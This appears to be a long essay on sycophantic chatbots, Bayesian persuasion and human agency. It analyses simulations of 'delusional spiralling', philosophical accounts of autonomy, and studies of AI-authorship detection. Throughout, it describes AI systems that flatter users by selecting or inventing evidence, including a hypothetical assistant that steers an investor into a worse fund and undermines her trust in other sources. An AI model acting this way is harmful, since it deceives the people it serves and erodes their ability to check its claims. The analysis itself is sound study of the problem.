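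It isn't obvious that the prosecutor has misled the judge. She correctly thinks each flagged defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. Her average belief across all 100 cases is still 30 per cent, since she puts 60 cases at 50 per cent and 40 at zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit Bayes' rule places on a persuader, who can spread out a rational person's beliefs but cannot shift their average. The judge also makes no more errors than before, though she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. But the prosecutor has changed her decisions, by making as many defendants as possible seem just likely enough to be guilty for her to convict them.

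### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) compare their result in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to the prosecutor example. Their chatbot is *sycophantic*, meaning that it tends to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It will support whatever she says, whereas the prosecutor seeks a conviction.

The user is trying to settle a question with two possible answers, H = 1, which is true, and H = 0, which is false. (In the paper it is whether vaccines are safe. For Ines, H = 0 would be the claim that the high-fee fund is better.) Each round of conversation has four steps:

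1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in line with her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure of H = 0, she voices H = 0 in 70 per cent of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two data points. Each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth and a 40 per cent chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one data point to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

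In the third step, with probability π (its sycophancy rate), the bot makes the report that will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of its two data points at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues built one version of the bot that can invent data when it flatters, and another that can only choose which true data point to report.

They also modelled two users. The naive user assumes the bot is always impartial. The informed user knows the bot's strategy except for the value of π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises this estimate along with her view of H as the conversation goes on.

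The team simulated 10,000 100-round conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Every user started undecided. The team counted how many users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

| | Bot that may invent data | Bot that reports only true data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Close to zero at π = 0, rising to 50% at π = 1; clearly above the impartial bot from π = 0.1 | Lower, but still rising with π; clearly above the impartial bot from π = 0.1 |
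| Informed user | Much lower at every π; clearly above the impartial bot only from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from about 0.6 | Lower than for the naive user; clearly above the impartial bot from π = 0.2, and higher than with the inventing bot |

The figure in the first row is 50 per cent because at π = 1 the inventing bot only echoes the user, so the conversation contains no information about the world. Users become certain of whichever answer they happened to lean towards early on, which is wrong for half of them.

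Invented data accounts for only part of the damage. Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents data at random. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot did at every π above zero. Random errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so a mistaken opinion doesn't prompt more errors that support it.

The informed user is safer with a very sycophantic bot than with a moderately sycophantic one, because when replies nearly always match her opinion, she recognizes the sycophancy and stops listening. She also does worse with the bot that reports only true data than with the one that invents data. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing false ones. If so, forcing chatbots to be accurate helps trusting users more than wary ones.

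### The same fifty stories

Suppose that Ines's assistant reports only true stories and always selects (π = 1), and that for fifty rounds she keeps telling it that the high-fee fund is better. She is wrong, because only 40 per cent of stories favour that fund. But the assistant draws two stories at a time, and the chance that neither favours the fund is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. It can therefore show her a favourable story 64 per cent of the time.

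In fifty rounds she can expect about 32 favourable stories and 18 unfavourable ones. If she is naive, each favourable story multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. To pass 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1, she needs a surplus of 12 favourable stories, because 1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 130. Her expected surplus of 14 leaves her 99.7 per cent sure of something false, even though every story she read was true.

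Now suppose she knows that the assistant always shows her the more favourable of two stories. If the fund were better, each story would favour it 60 per cent of the time, and at least one of the two would do so 84 per cent of the time. If it were worse, at least one would favour it 64 per cent of the time. A favourable story therefore multiplies her odds that the fund is better by only about 1.31 (0.84 ÷ 0.64). An unfavourable story is much stronger evidence, because the assistant shows one only when both stories are unfavourable. That happens 36 per cent of the time if the fund is worse and 16 per cent of the time if it is better, so she divides her odds by 2.25. One unfavourable story cancels about three favourable ones. After the same fifty stories, she is 99.7 per cent sure of the truth.

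In the simulations, a naive user who has doubts will sometimes voice the true answer instead of repeating one opinion for fifty rounds. The bot then supports the true answer, which keeps many naive users from becoming convinced of the falsehood. With the paper's settings, a naive user who talks to a bot that always selects among true data has roughly a 15 per cent chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

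### A ceiling of one in ninety-nine

There is a limit on how often this can happen to a user whose picture of the bot is correct, and it follows from the numbers in the example. The high-fee fund is worse. In 64 per cent of rounds, the informed Ines multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.3125, and in the other 36 per cent she divides them by 2.25. Her average multiplier is 0.84 + 0.16, or exactly 1. The average is also 1 for any other reasoner who puts the correct chances into Bayes' rule, whatever the bot's strategy. For the naive Ines it is 0.96 + 0.24, or 1.2, so her odds on the falsehood grow by an average of a fifth per round.

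If 9,900 informed users all start with odds of 1 on the falsehood, their odds add up to 9,900. Anyone who reaches odds of 99, which is 99 per cent confidence, stops there. Since the average multiplier is 1, the total should stay at about 9,900 however long the others continue. Nobody's odds can be negative, so on average at most 100 users, or one in 99 (about 1 per cent), can reach 99.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) state in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* that if a quantity of this kind starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Because this limits the chance of ever reaching c, a bot can't get round it by talking for longer or by ending the conversation at a convenient moment.

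The informed user in the simulations doesn't know π, which loosens the limit a little. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives a version for such unknown quantities that bounds an average weighted by the reasoner's starting beliefs. Here, the informed user's rate, averaged over all the values of π she thought equally likely, cannot exceed about 1 per cent. The rate could be higher than that at one particular π, but only if it is lower at others.

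The published results are consistent with this. Chandra and colleagues report that their two remedies, restricting the bot to true data and informing users of its bias, in some cases left spiralling only slightly more common than with an impartial bot. Konigsberg (2026) reran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that, at a high sycophancy rate, about 45 per cent of naive users spiralled, compared with effectively none of the informed users.

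The paper's title is accurate but covers two very different results. An ideal Bayesian who wrongly believes the bot is impartial can be misled half the time. One who understands the bot's strategy faces a risk of about 1 per cent at most, averaged as above, and some of that risk would exist even with an honest source. If the bot really is impartial, an undecided naive user still has about a 0.8 per cent chance of eventually becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, because honest data can mislead by chance.

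Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is fair, but the rate to multiply by a billion is the difference between the sycophantic bot's rate and an impartial bot's, which for informed users is smaller still.

The ceiling also explains why the prosecutor did so well. His judge convicts once she is 50 per cent sure of guilt. If she insisted on being 99 per cent sure, he could get about three innocent people convicted per thousand defendants instead of 300. People who demand strong evidence are harder to exploit in this way than people who act on weak evidence. If Ines would move her savings once she was 90 per cent sure, the ceiling on her chance of being wrongly persuaded would rise from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. It would also rise, to about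 4 per cent, if she still required 99 per cent confidence but had begun 80 per cent sure that the high-fee fund was better.

### Knowing that it selects, but not from how much

The informed user is protected by an accurate picture of how the bot works, which requires much more than knowing that it is biased. This user knows how many data points the bot draws, how common each kind is under either answer, and what rule the bot uses to select among them. No one who uses a real chatbot knows these things.

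It is easy to see what a modest error does. Suppose Ines knows that the assistant always selects, and thinks it chooses from two stories when it really chooses from ten. She goes on saying that the high-fee fund is better. With ten true stories to choose from, the assistant can find a favourable one 99.4 per cent of the time even though the fund is worse. Each of these should barely move her, because she would see almost as many either way. But she multiplies her odds by 1.31 each time, as she would be right to do if there were only two stories, and after 17 in a row she passes 99 per cent. The chance of such a run is about 90 per cent. She knew about the bias and corrected for it, but she corrected too little. (A real person might find 17 agreeable stories in a row suspicious. The ideal reasoner can't, unless a larger pool was among the possibilities she started with.)

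A real chatbot chooses from far more than ten facts. People who read a notice such as "this assistant may tend to agree with you" learn that there is a bias but have to guess its size. Most warned users therefore fall somewhere between the two users the paper simulates, and the simulations don't show where.

In the simulations the bot's strategy is fixed, but companies can change theirs in response to users. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its system to look as reliable as its advertising. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing from agreement as such. Checking surprising answers is a sensible and commonly recommended habit, but in this model it rewards the company for avoiding them.

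### From simulated users to real ones

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal reasoners an upper limit on how well people can be expected to resist, so if the ideal reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised when humans are. This is plausible as a rough guide, but it isn't strictly true. A user who ignores the chatbot completely will never spiral, while the ideal reasoner sometimes will, because it is trying to learn and accepts a small risk of error. Real people are often stubborn, as Mercier's evidence on failed propaganda suggests, and in this setting stubbornness protects them. They also depart from Bayes' rule in less helpful ways. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carry their beliefs about an AI system from one task to another when they should start afresh.

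Some experimental evidence suggests that selected truths mislead real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with the help of a chatbot. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. One version of the chatbot then offered sets that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, such as 8-10-12. Another offered even numbers from a random list. The rule was found by 8.4 per cent of people with the confirming chatbot, 29.5 per cent with the random one, and 5.9 per cent with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which sets to show.

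The confirming chatbot never showed a set that broke the rule, so it resembles the simulated bot that reports only true data. People's confidence in their guesses rose by about 10 points out of 100 with this chatbot and fell by 57 points with the random sets. Nobody had told these people how the chatbot picked its examples, so the experiment supports the simulations' account of naive users but doesn't test their account of informed ones. The task also took about five minutes, and the stakes were low.

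It is also uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are on the model's scale. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50 to 70 per cent, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths give that study's overall figure as 58.2 per cent, but report that the systems switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither number directly measures how often a chatbot chooses evidence to please the user.

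The simulated user also has nobody else to talk to, whereas Ines has a sister, a bank statement and the newspapers. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a different model, in which outside evidence can reach the user. In that model, the evidence can reverse a spiral if it is genuine and strong enough to overcome the chatbot's flattery, though this is harder when the chatbot supplies true but cherry-picked information. This result also comes from a mathematical model, but it is consistent with the argument that manipulation has to reach most of a person's checks before an error will last.

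No one in the simulations becomes worse at noticing manipulation. The user reasons as well in round 100 as in round 1, and the informed user gets better at judging the bot because her estimate of π improves with practice. The simulations show how a false belief could take hold without any decline in ability, so a real person's spiral is not by itself evidence of such a decline. Chandra and colleagues mention two well-known users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling, whereas the informed user in the model would have acted on that suspicion.

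Even in the model, awareness of the bias can't replace the information that a bad source fails to provide. An informed user who realises that her bot mostly invents things will discount what it tells her, and her confidence in either answer will stay close to 50 per cent. She avoids the false belief but still doesn't know which answer is true.

Konigsberg argues that the informed user also harms others. In his simulation, each user went on to talk to a friend who trusted her, and he measured how far the friend's beliefs ended up from where they would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. Informed users caused 85 to 95 per cent as much of this distortion as naive ones, and he concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly anyone else. But his measure counts both friends who pick up a falsehood and friends who learn nothing because the informed user had nothing to pass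 on. At least part of the distortion he attributes to informed users must come from friends who learned nothing, and those friends can still ask someone else.

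## Why would agency depend on seeing reality accurately?

Ines wanted her savings to grow, compared two funds as well as she could, and bought the high-fee one because she thought it would do better. Nobody forced her, and she would say the decision was hers. But the company behind the app wanted her money in that fund and got it there. If the company had owned a different fund, she would probably have bought that one.

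Whether the company took more than her money depends on what it means to act for oneself. *Agency* is, roughly, the capacity to do things on purpose. Cooking lunch exercises it, unlike digesting lunch. *Autonomy* is self-government, which also requires acting on purposes and reasons that are one's own. A soldier who carries out orders he despises has agency but not much autonomy. Philosophers developed several of the best-known accounts of autonomy while arguing about free will and moral responsibility. Their usual examples were addicts and people with devices in their brains, and the accounts fit a badly advised investor less well.

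### Having the will one wants

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be their will.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he wants to be rid of, so his will isn't free. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which of his desires should win. He lacks free will too, but only by default, because he has no preference about which desire moves him.

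Ines passes this test easily. She acted on a desire to look after her savings, and she wants that desire to move her. The assistant did not change that desire. Frankfurt even allows that a person's will "may remain as free as it was before" when they have unknowingly lost the freedom to do what they want. Someone who doesn't know that the room they are in is locked, for example, can still decide freely whether to leave.

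It wouldn't matter to Frankfurt that the company planted the belief, either. In a 2024 survey, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr quote his view that how autonomously people choose does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led them to choose. For him, it depends on what goes on in their heads at about the time they act.

### Responding to reasons

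Fischer and Ravizza care more about how an action came about. On their view, people have the control that moral responsibility requires if the action comes from their own process of deciding and that process responds to reasons. *Reasons-responsiveness* means, roughly, that if there had been good reasons to do otherwise, the person would have recognized and responded to them.

In *Four Views on Free Will*, a debate by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, Fischer imagines a neurosurgeon called Black who wants Jones to vote for the Democrat. Black secretly monitors Jones's brain and will force that choice electronically if Jones is about to choose the Republican. Jones votes for the Democrat for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have voted differently, but Fischer still holds him responsible because his vote came from ordinary deliberation that was responsive to reasons.

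Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, adds that the theory sets a higher standard for people's ability to recognize reasons than for their readiness to act on them. He also explains that people make a decision-making process their own by taking responsibility for it. They do this as they grow up, by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that other people can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. If a surgeon implanted in Jones a new way of responding to reasons, it would be the surgeon's and not Jones's, however well it tracked reasons.

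Whether Ines responded to reasons depends on what counts as her process of deciding. If it is only her own deliberation, she did, because she would have chosen differently if someone had told her about the fees. If it also includes the assistant that supplies her facts, she didn't, because the assistant would have recommended the other fund regardless, even though the index fund was the better choice all along. Fischer admits that it is hard to say in general what makes two processes the same or different. For someone who gets nearly all her financial information from one source, whether she was in control depends on which process counts as hers.

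Fischer also treats knowledge as a condition of responsibility separate from control. He could therefore say that Ines was fully in control but excuse her bad choice because she was ignorant. This works well enough for deciding whether to blame her, but it is less satisfying as a description of what happened to her, because the company kept her ignorant in order to determine how she used that control.

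### The murderer who passes every test

Derk Pereboom, in his part of the book by Fischer and colleagues, describes a man who seems to meet all these conditions without being his own master. Professor Plum murders Ms White for personal advantage, and Pereboom gives four versions of how he came to do it:

1. Neuroscientists press buttons just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish.
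2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in such situations.
3. His family and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

In every version, Plum wants to kill White and wants that desire to move him. The desire isn't irresistible, since he would have held back if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He also usually behaves morally when he has little to gain by doing otherwise. He therefore meets both Frankfurt's and Fischer's conditions for responsibility, but most people are reluctant to hold him responsible, at least in the first version. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next could make him responsible, and concludes that nobody is morally responsible for an action if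 a deterministic process produced it from factors beyond their control.

Some philosophers resist this argument by accepting that Plum is responsible even in the first version, as Frankfurt must, given his view. Michael McKenna starts from the other end, arguing that an open-minded person should be undecided about the ordinary man in version four, and therefore about the others. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has suggested that people who hesitate to hold manipulated people responsible are reacting to the victims' lack of autonomy, and he doesn't think responsibility requires autonomy. If he is right, Plum's case is better evidence about self-government than about blame, which makes it more relevant to Ines.

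Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that an action produced by direct manipulation isn't an exercise of intentional agency at all. That claim is hard to apply to Ines, because the assistant influenced her only by giving her things to think about.

A more important difference between Plum and Ines is that the neuroscientists change how Plum weighs reasons without changing his knowledge of the facts, so he knows that he is killing White. The assistant gave Ines false beliefs but didn't change her values. Plum's case therefore suggests that someone can endorse their desires, respond to reasons and still be carrying out another person's plan, but a different argument is needed to show that agency requires accurate beliefs.

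### Turning the signpost

Suppose a driver wants to reach the coast, but someone has turned the signpost at a crossroads. The driver follows the sign and heads inland, even though he still wants to see the sea, reasons correctly from what he reads, and controls the car the whole way.

To act on purpose is to choose means to an end, and people can only choose among the means they believe they have. If someone knows that a driver wants to reach the coast, and controls what he believes about the roads, they can largely choose which road he takes. They don't have to change his goal, and are better off leaving it alone, because his wish to reach the coast keeps him driving.

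This kind of control is limited. The person who turns the sign has to know where the driver wants to go, and can't make him do something he would refuse however it was described. This control also works best on people who reason well, since a careless driver might not read the sign. The prosecutor who designed his tests to win convictions relied on the judge to calculate correctly.

The driver is still an agent, because he turned left on purpose. But he didn't mean to drive away from the coast, and that was what the other person wanted him to do. Ines likewise bought a fund on purpose, but she didn't mean to pay higher fees for a lower return. The idea that agency requires accuracy is most plausible if it means that people act for themselves only to the extent that what they are doing is roughly what they think they are doing.

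A critic could answer that the driver's agency is intact and only its results are bad, just as an archer who misses because of a gust of wind hasn't become a worse archer. This dispute is partly about whether "agency" means an ability or its successful use, and the answer will matter when someone has lost the ability itself.

### What if nobody ever finds out?

The driver wants to reach the sea, so a false belief about the roads is bad for him by his own standards. Accuracy may matter only as a means of getting what one wants, but Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, argues that it matters for its own sake.

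Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. While you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you don't remember the tank. He thinks most people would not plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person. They also want contact with a reality that people haven't made.

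In 1989 he returned to the subject with a more ordinary example. Someone finds their life deeply satisfying, but all of that satisfaction depends on deceptions they will never detect. Critics and friends pretend to admire their art, their partner is unfaithful, and their children seem loving but detest them. Few people would want such a life for their own child, however pleasant it felt.

Nozick adds that what is valuable is the connection to reality, "not simply having within ourselves true beliefs". He thinks knowing something involves tracking the facts, which roughly means that you would have believed something else if the facts had been different. Someone can hold a true belief without tracking the facts. If the company would have told Ines that its fund was better whatever the figures were, and she would have believed it, she is no more connected to the facts in a year when the company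 happens to be right than in a year when it is wrong.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people refuse the machine because they don't want to abandon the life they have been living, whether or not that life is real. This makes their refusal weaker evidence that they value reality, but it doesn't obviously weaken the example of the deceived artist, where nobody has to exchange one life for another. Nozick was also mainly asking what makes a life good, and someone could hold that the artist acts with full autonomy but misses something valuable. But Nozick does connect a good life with autonomy. He writes that what people want may be "to live (an active verb) ourselves", and that a person in the machine wouldn't seem to make any choices. The claim about choices is too strong for the artist, who does decide what to paint.

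### Letting a machine hold one's beliefs

People take an active part in forming their beliefs when they look things up, weigh what they find or change their minds. This is called *epistemic agency*, which Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, treats as control over how one forms and revises beliefs. This control is always incomplete. You can't decide to believe that it is raining on a dry day, and philosophers disagree about whether belief is ever voluntary. But people can step back from a belief and ask whether they should keep it.

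Coeckelbergh borrows the example of Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. AI could make it harder for her to give up the belief. A propagandist could use AI to target her. Even if no one intends harm, systems that make correlations easy to find could show her one between skin colour and success in her society, which she might take as support for her belief. He argues that Claire remains free in principle to change her mind, but that these conditions make it harder to use that freedom.

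Influence that makes it harder to change your mind seems to threaten agency, but that description covers too much, since a persuasive friend with a good argument can have the same effect. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) makes a more useful distinction between delegating inquiry and offloading a belief. A person who asks an AI system to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then decides, has only delegated the research. They offload a belief if they accept a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, or keep believing it because the system keeps affirming it.

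Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system produced, then reasons or acts on it, and the belief goes on guiding them later and in other situations. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a posh crowd, although by their own standards they would have chosen the cheaper Aldi. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the belief has to last. It first requires all three conditions, but later allows that the first two may be enough.)

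Ines began by delegating a task to the assistant, asking it to compare two funds. She had moved to offloading by the time she was going back to it with every doubt and keeping her belief because the assistant reassured her.

People can offload true beliefs as well as false ones. Guingrich and colleagues worry that people may become unable to explain in their own terms what they believe and why, and may respond less to reasons while still feeling that the belief is their own. But most people who believe that germs cause disease would also struggle to give the evidence. They distinguish AI from ordinary human testimony because AI generates or frames claims in ways the user would not have reached alone, but a good textbook does that too. Their argument is also conceptual, with no data on how often offloading happens. Offloading seems worrying because it makes a belief hard to reconsider, since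 someone who has stopped keeping track of the reasons for it may not know what would count against it.

### The forest that looked like scrub

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines lost power in a way that can be applied to real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. It describes people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

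In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know what is there, but be subtly pressured by the conversation into ranking economic needs above protecting it, which isn't what they really think. Or they might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but lack time and ask the assistant to write their public comment, which then misstates their position. The first two failures can also run the other way. For example, an assistant also disempowers someone by convincing them that worthless scrub is precious forest.

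The part about beliefs is a simple form of the accuracy condition. Sharma and colleagues add that disempowerment can't be reduced to diminished agency, because people can act very effectively on values they acquired through coercion or manipulation. They use "agency" to mean something like effectiveness. If it means governing oneself, as it does for many philosophers, disempowerment and diminished agency are much closer.

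They also define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, so the person with the misleading public comment was disempowered even though they could have written an accurate one. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. The loss counts only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it.

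The ability to notice manipulation looks like that kind of skill. But if only outcomes count, losing it disempowers people only when some belief, judgement or action goes wrong as a result. Sharma and colleagues don't fully settle whether only outcomes count, because they also write that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". It made sense for their purposes to leave capacities out, since they could study only single conversations, which are poor evidence of what a person can do.

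### Four problems for the accuracy condition

A natural view is that agency requires accurate beliefs only about things that affect what a person is trying to do. If it required accurate beliefs in general, nobody would ever have had much agency. For centuries, navigators who believed that the heavens revolved around the Earth still found their way by the stars, because they knew where a given star would rise.

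Even that version doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a planted one. Suppose Ines's neighbour misreads a table in the newspaper and puts $20,000 into the same fund. Like her, he ends the year with $1,200 less than he would have had in the index fund, and his belief is just as false. But Ines holds her false belief because the company planted it.

This difference may not affect what the victim has lost. De Marco and Cyr discuss Sally, a gentle woman whose values psychologists replace overnight with a murderer's, and Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Both kill a neighbour. If neither is responsible, the presence of a manipulator can't be what excuses Sally. Pereboom makes the same point about Plum by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that nobody designed. These cases are about values and blame, not false beliefs, but they suggest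 that a planted error and an honest one might damage a person's agency equally, even though only one involves a wrongdoer.

Some false beliefs also help people get what they want. A patient who overestimates her chance of walking again may keep up exhausting exercises that she would otherwise have abandoned, and walk because of them. Her overestimate might not have helped if she had also been wrong about which exercises to do, so some errors are more dangerous than others.

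Finally, people often have accurate beliefs because they defer to someone else. A patient who takes her surgeon's word about an operation can't assess the surgeon's reasons, and would probably be less accurate if she tried to judge for herself. Sharma and colleagues accept that such deference need not be a problem. But Ines also relies on someone whose reasoning she can't follow, and in a year when the company's fund happens to do well, her beliefs are true too. Accuracy alone therefore can't explain why only Ines has grounds for complaint.

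### Three possible repairs

One repair is to replace accuracy with responsiveness to evidence, so that people must be willing to revise their beliefs when the evidence requires it, whether or not those beliefs are true. The neighbour meets this requirement because he would correct himself if he read the table again. The requirement also resembles Fischer and Ravizza's view. But the ideal reasoner who wrongly thinks her chatbot is impartial meets it too, and she can still be badly misled. Excluding her would mean requiring responsiveness to more than the evidence that reaches her, including any evidence about how the chatbot selects what she sees.

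A different repair uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as *non-domination*. On his view, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave couldn't stop him. Pettit is writing about political freedom, but the idea extends naturally to belief. People's agency would suffer when someone else has unchecked control over whether they are mistaken. That explains why Ines has a complaint and her neighbour doesn't, and why trusting a surgeon is usually fine, since professional bodies, courts and other surgeons limit what a surgeon can get away with.

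But non-domination barely applies to errors that nobody controls. Suppose a flaw in training makes a chatbot mislead its users about money, and no one at the company intended this or knows about it. Nobody is using the chatbot to direct their choices, but the users may be just as lost as Ines.

The remaining fix is to require that people could find out if they were wrong, by methods they might realistically use, including asking other people. The surgeon's patient meets this requirement because she can get a second opinion and will eventually discover whether she can walk. Ines meets it until the assistant persuades her to discount her sister and doubt her own arithmetic.

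This condition is vague, since Ines could in some sense always have read the fund's prospectus. It also implies that bad luck alone can diminish someone's agency. Before microscopes, for example, parents couldn't discover that germs caused their children's fevers. Saying that this diminished their agency may be less strange than it sounds. They wanted to protect their children and did what they thought would work, but had no way of learning that it didn't. Although nobody had wronged them, they lacked something that matters for acting effectively.

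The table applies the three repairs to the same cases.

| Case | Responds to evidence | Nobody else has unchecked control over the error | Could find out if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour misreads a table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient trusts her surgeon | Yes | Yes, if others hold the surgeon to account | Yes |
| Ines, once she distrusts her sister and herself | Only to evidence the assistant lets through | No | No |
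| A chatbot misleads its users by accident | Yes, to what it shows them | Yes | Only if they use other sources |
| Someone can't notice manipulation, and nobody is exploiting this | Yes, on other matters | Yes | Not if the error came from manipulation |

### When the planted belief is true

Suppose the high-fee fund grows by 12 per cent in a year, while the index fund grows by 9. Ines makes $2,400 and is delighted. The assistant told her the truth, and buying the fund served her values. Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by outcomes, and by that standard nothing about her investment has gone wrong. But the assistant would have recommended the fund even if it had been a bad choice, and it has also taught her to dismiss the people and calculations that could have exposed a mistake.

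Under the responsiveness repair, this is a problem only if people must also respond to evidence about the assistant. If they must, there is something wrong with how Ines holds her belief, because learning that the company owned the fund should make her less confident and may no longer do so. But then the problem is that she can't find out when the assistant is unreliable, which makes this repair hard to distinguish from the requirement that people be able to discover their errors.

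Non-domination gives a clearer objection. The company has the same power over Ines in a good year as in a bad one, and her ability to notice manipulation was one of the few checks on that power. On this view, losing that ability harms her even before anyone exploits her. But the harm depends on someone being able to. If the company went bankrupt and nobody else could exploit her, her weakened judgement would no longer leave her in anyone's power.

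Losing the ability to notice manipulation is a harm in itself only if agency requires that people could find out if they were wrong. On that view, Ines has lost one of the abilities that make up agency, whether or not her present beliefs are true and whether or not anyone wants to deceive her. This requirement also explains how she differs from the driver, who took a wrong turn but can still read signs and will know something is wrong when he doesn't reach the sea.

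Someone could object that losing the ability to notice manipulation is a risk rather than a harm in itself, just as a dead smoke alarm does no damage in a house that never catches fire. One reply is that an alarm only protects the house, whereas being able to tell whether one's beliefs are true is part of acting for oneself. Nozick's distinction between holding true beliefs and being connected to the facts supports this reply, but people who care only about outcomes have no strong reason to accept it. They can still think the loss is serious, depending on how often someone tries to exploit it and how much damage follows.

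## Can people tell that a message came from an AI, and does knowing protect them?

Ines always knew that her assistant was a program, and it misled her anyway. Still, the European Union's AI Act and California's BOT Act both have rules requiring AI systems to disclose that they are artificial, as *RealityTest* (2026) notes. Such rules are most useful if people can't recognize an AI on their own, and if knowing makes them harder to mislead. People do seem to need the disclosure, but there is little evidence that it makes them harder to persuade.

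### Guessing who wrote it

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports that in experiments published between 2021 and 2024, people were largely unable to tell AI-generated writing from human writing. Newer language models write better than those tested, so telling the difference has probably become harder, though readers have also had more practice.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment in which people read short political messages, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with factual errors corrected by hand. In the group that saw no author's name, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of the 70 per cent who gave a definite answer, more than half were wrong. If willingness to give a definite answer is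 a rough measure of confidence, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here.

But this group saw no human-written messages, so the figures can't separate poor detection from a habit of assuming that people write things.

### It doesn't cross their minds

People taking a detection test know to look for AI writing, but people reading ordinary emails get no such hint. In late 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email, written by ChatGPT, was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. Participants learned one of four things about the email, chosen at random, and then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

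| What the reader learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it, word by word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Zero is the average across everyone, and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. People who knew that a chatbot had written the email thought much worse of Alex. Any suspicion among readers who were told nothing should therefore have lowered their ratings, but their ratings showed no such drop.

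Readers' suspicion can be estimated from their ratings. Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader's impression falls between that of a reader certain of a human writer and that of a reader certain of a chatbot, in proportion to how likely a chatbot seems. The third group's rating lies about a fifth of the way from 0.39 (certain of a human) to −0.94 (certain of a chatbot), as if these readers saw a 19 per cent chance that a chatbot wrote the message. The same method gives an estimate of zero for the readers who learned nothing, or about 6 per cent at most within the margin of error.

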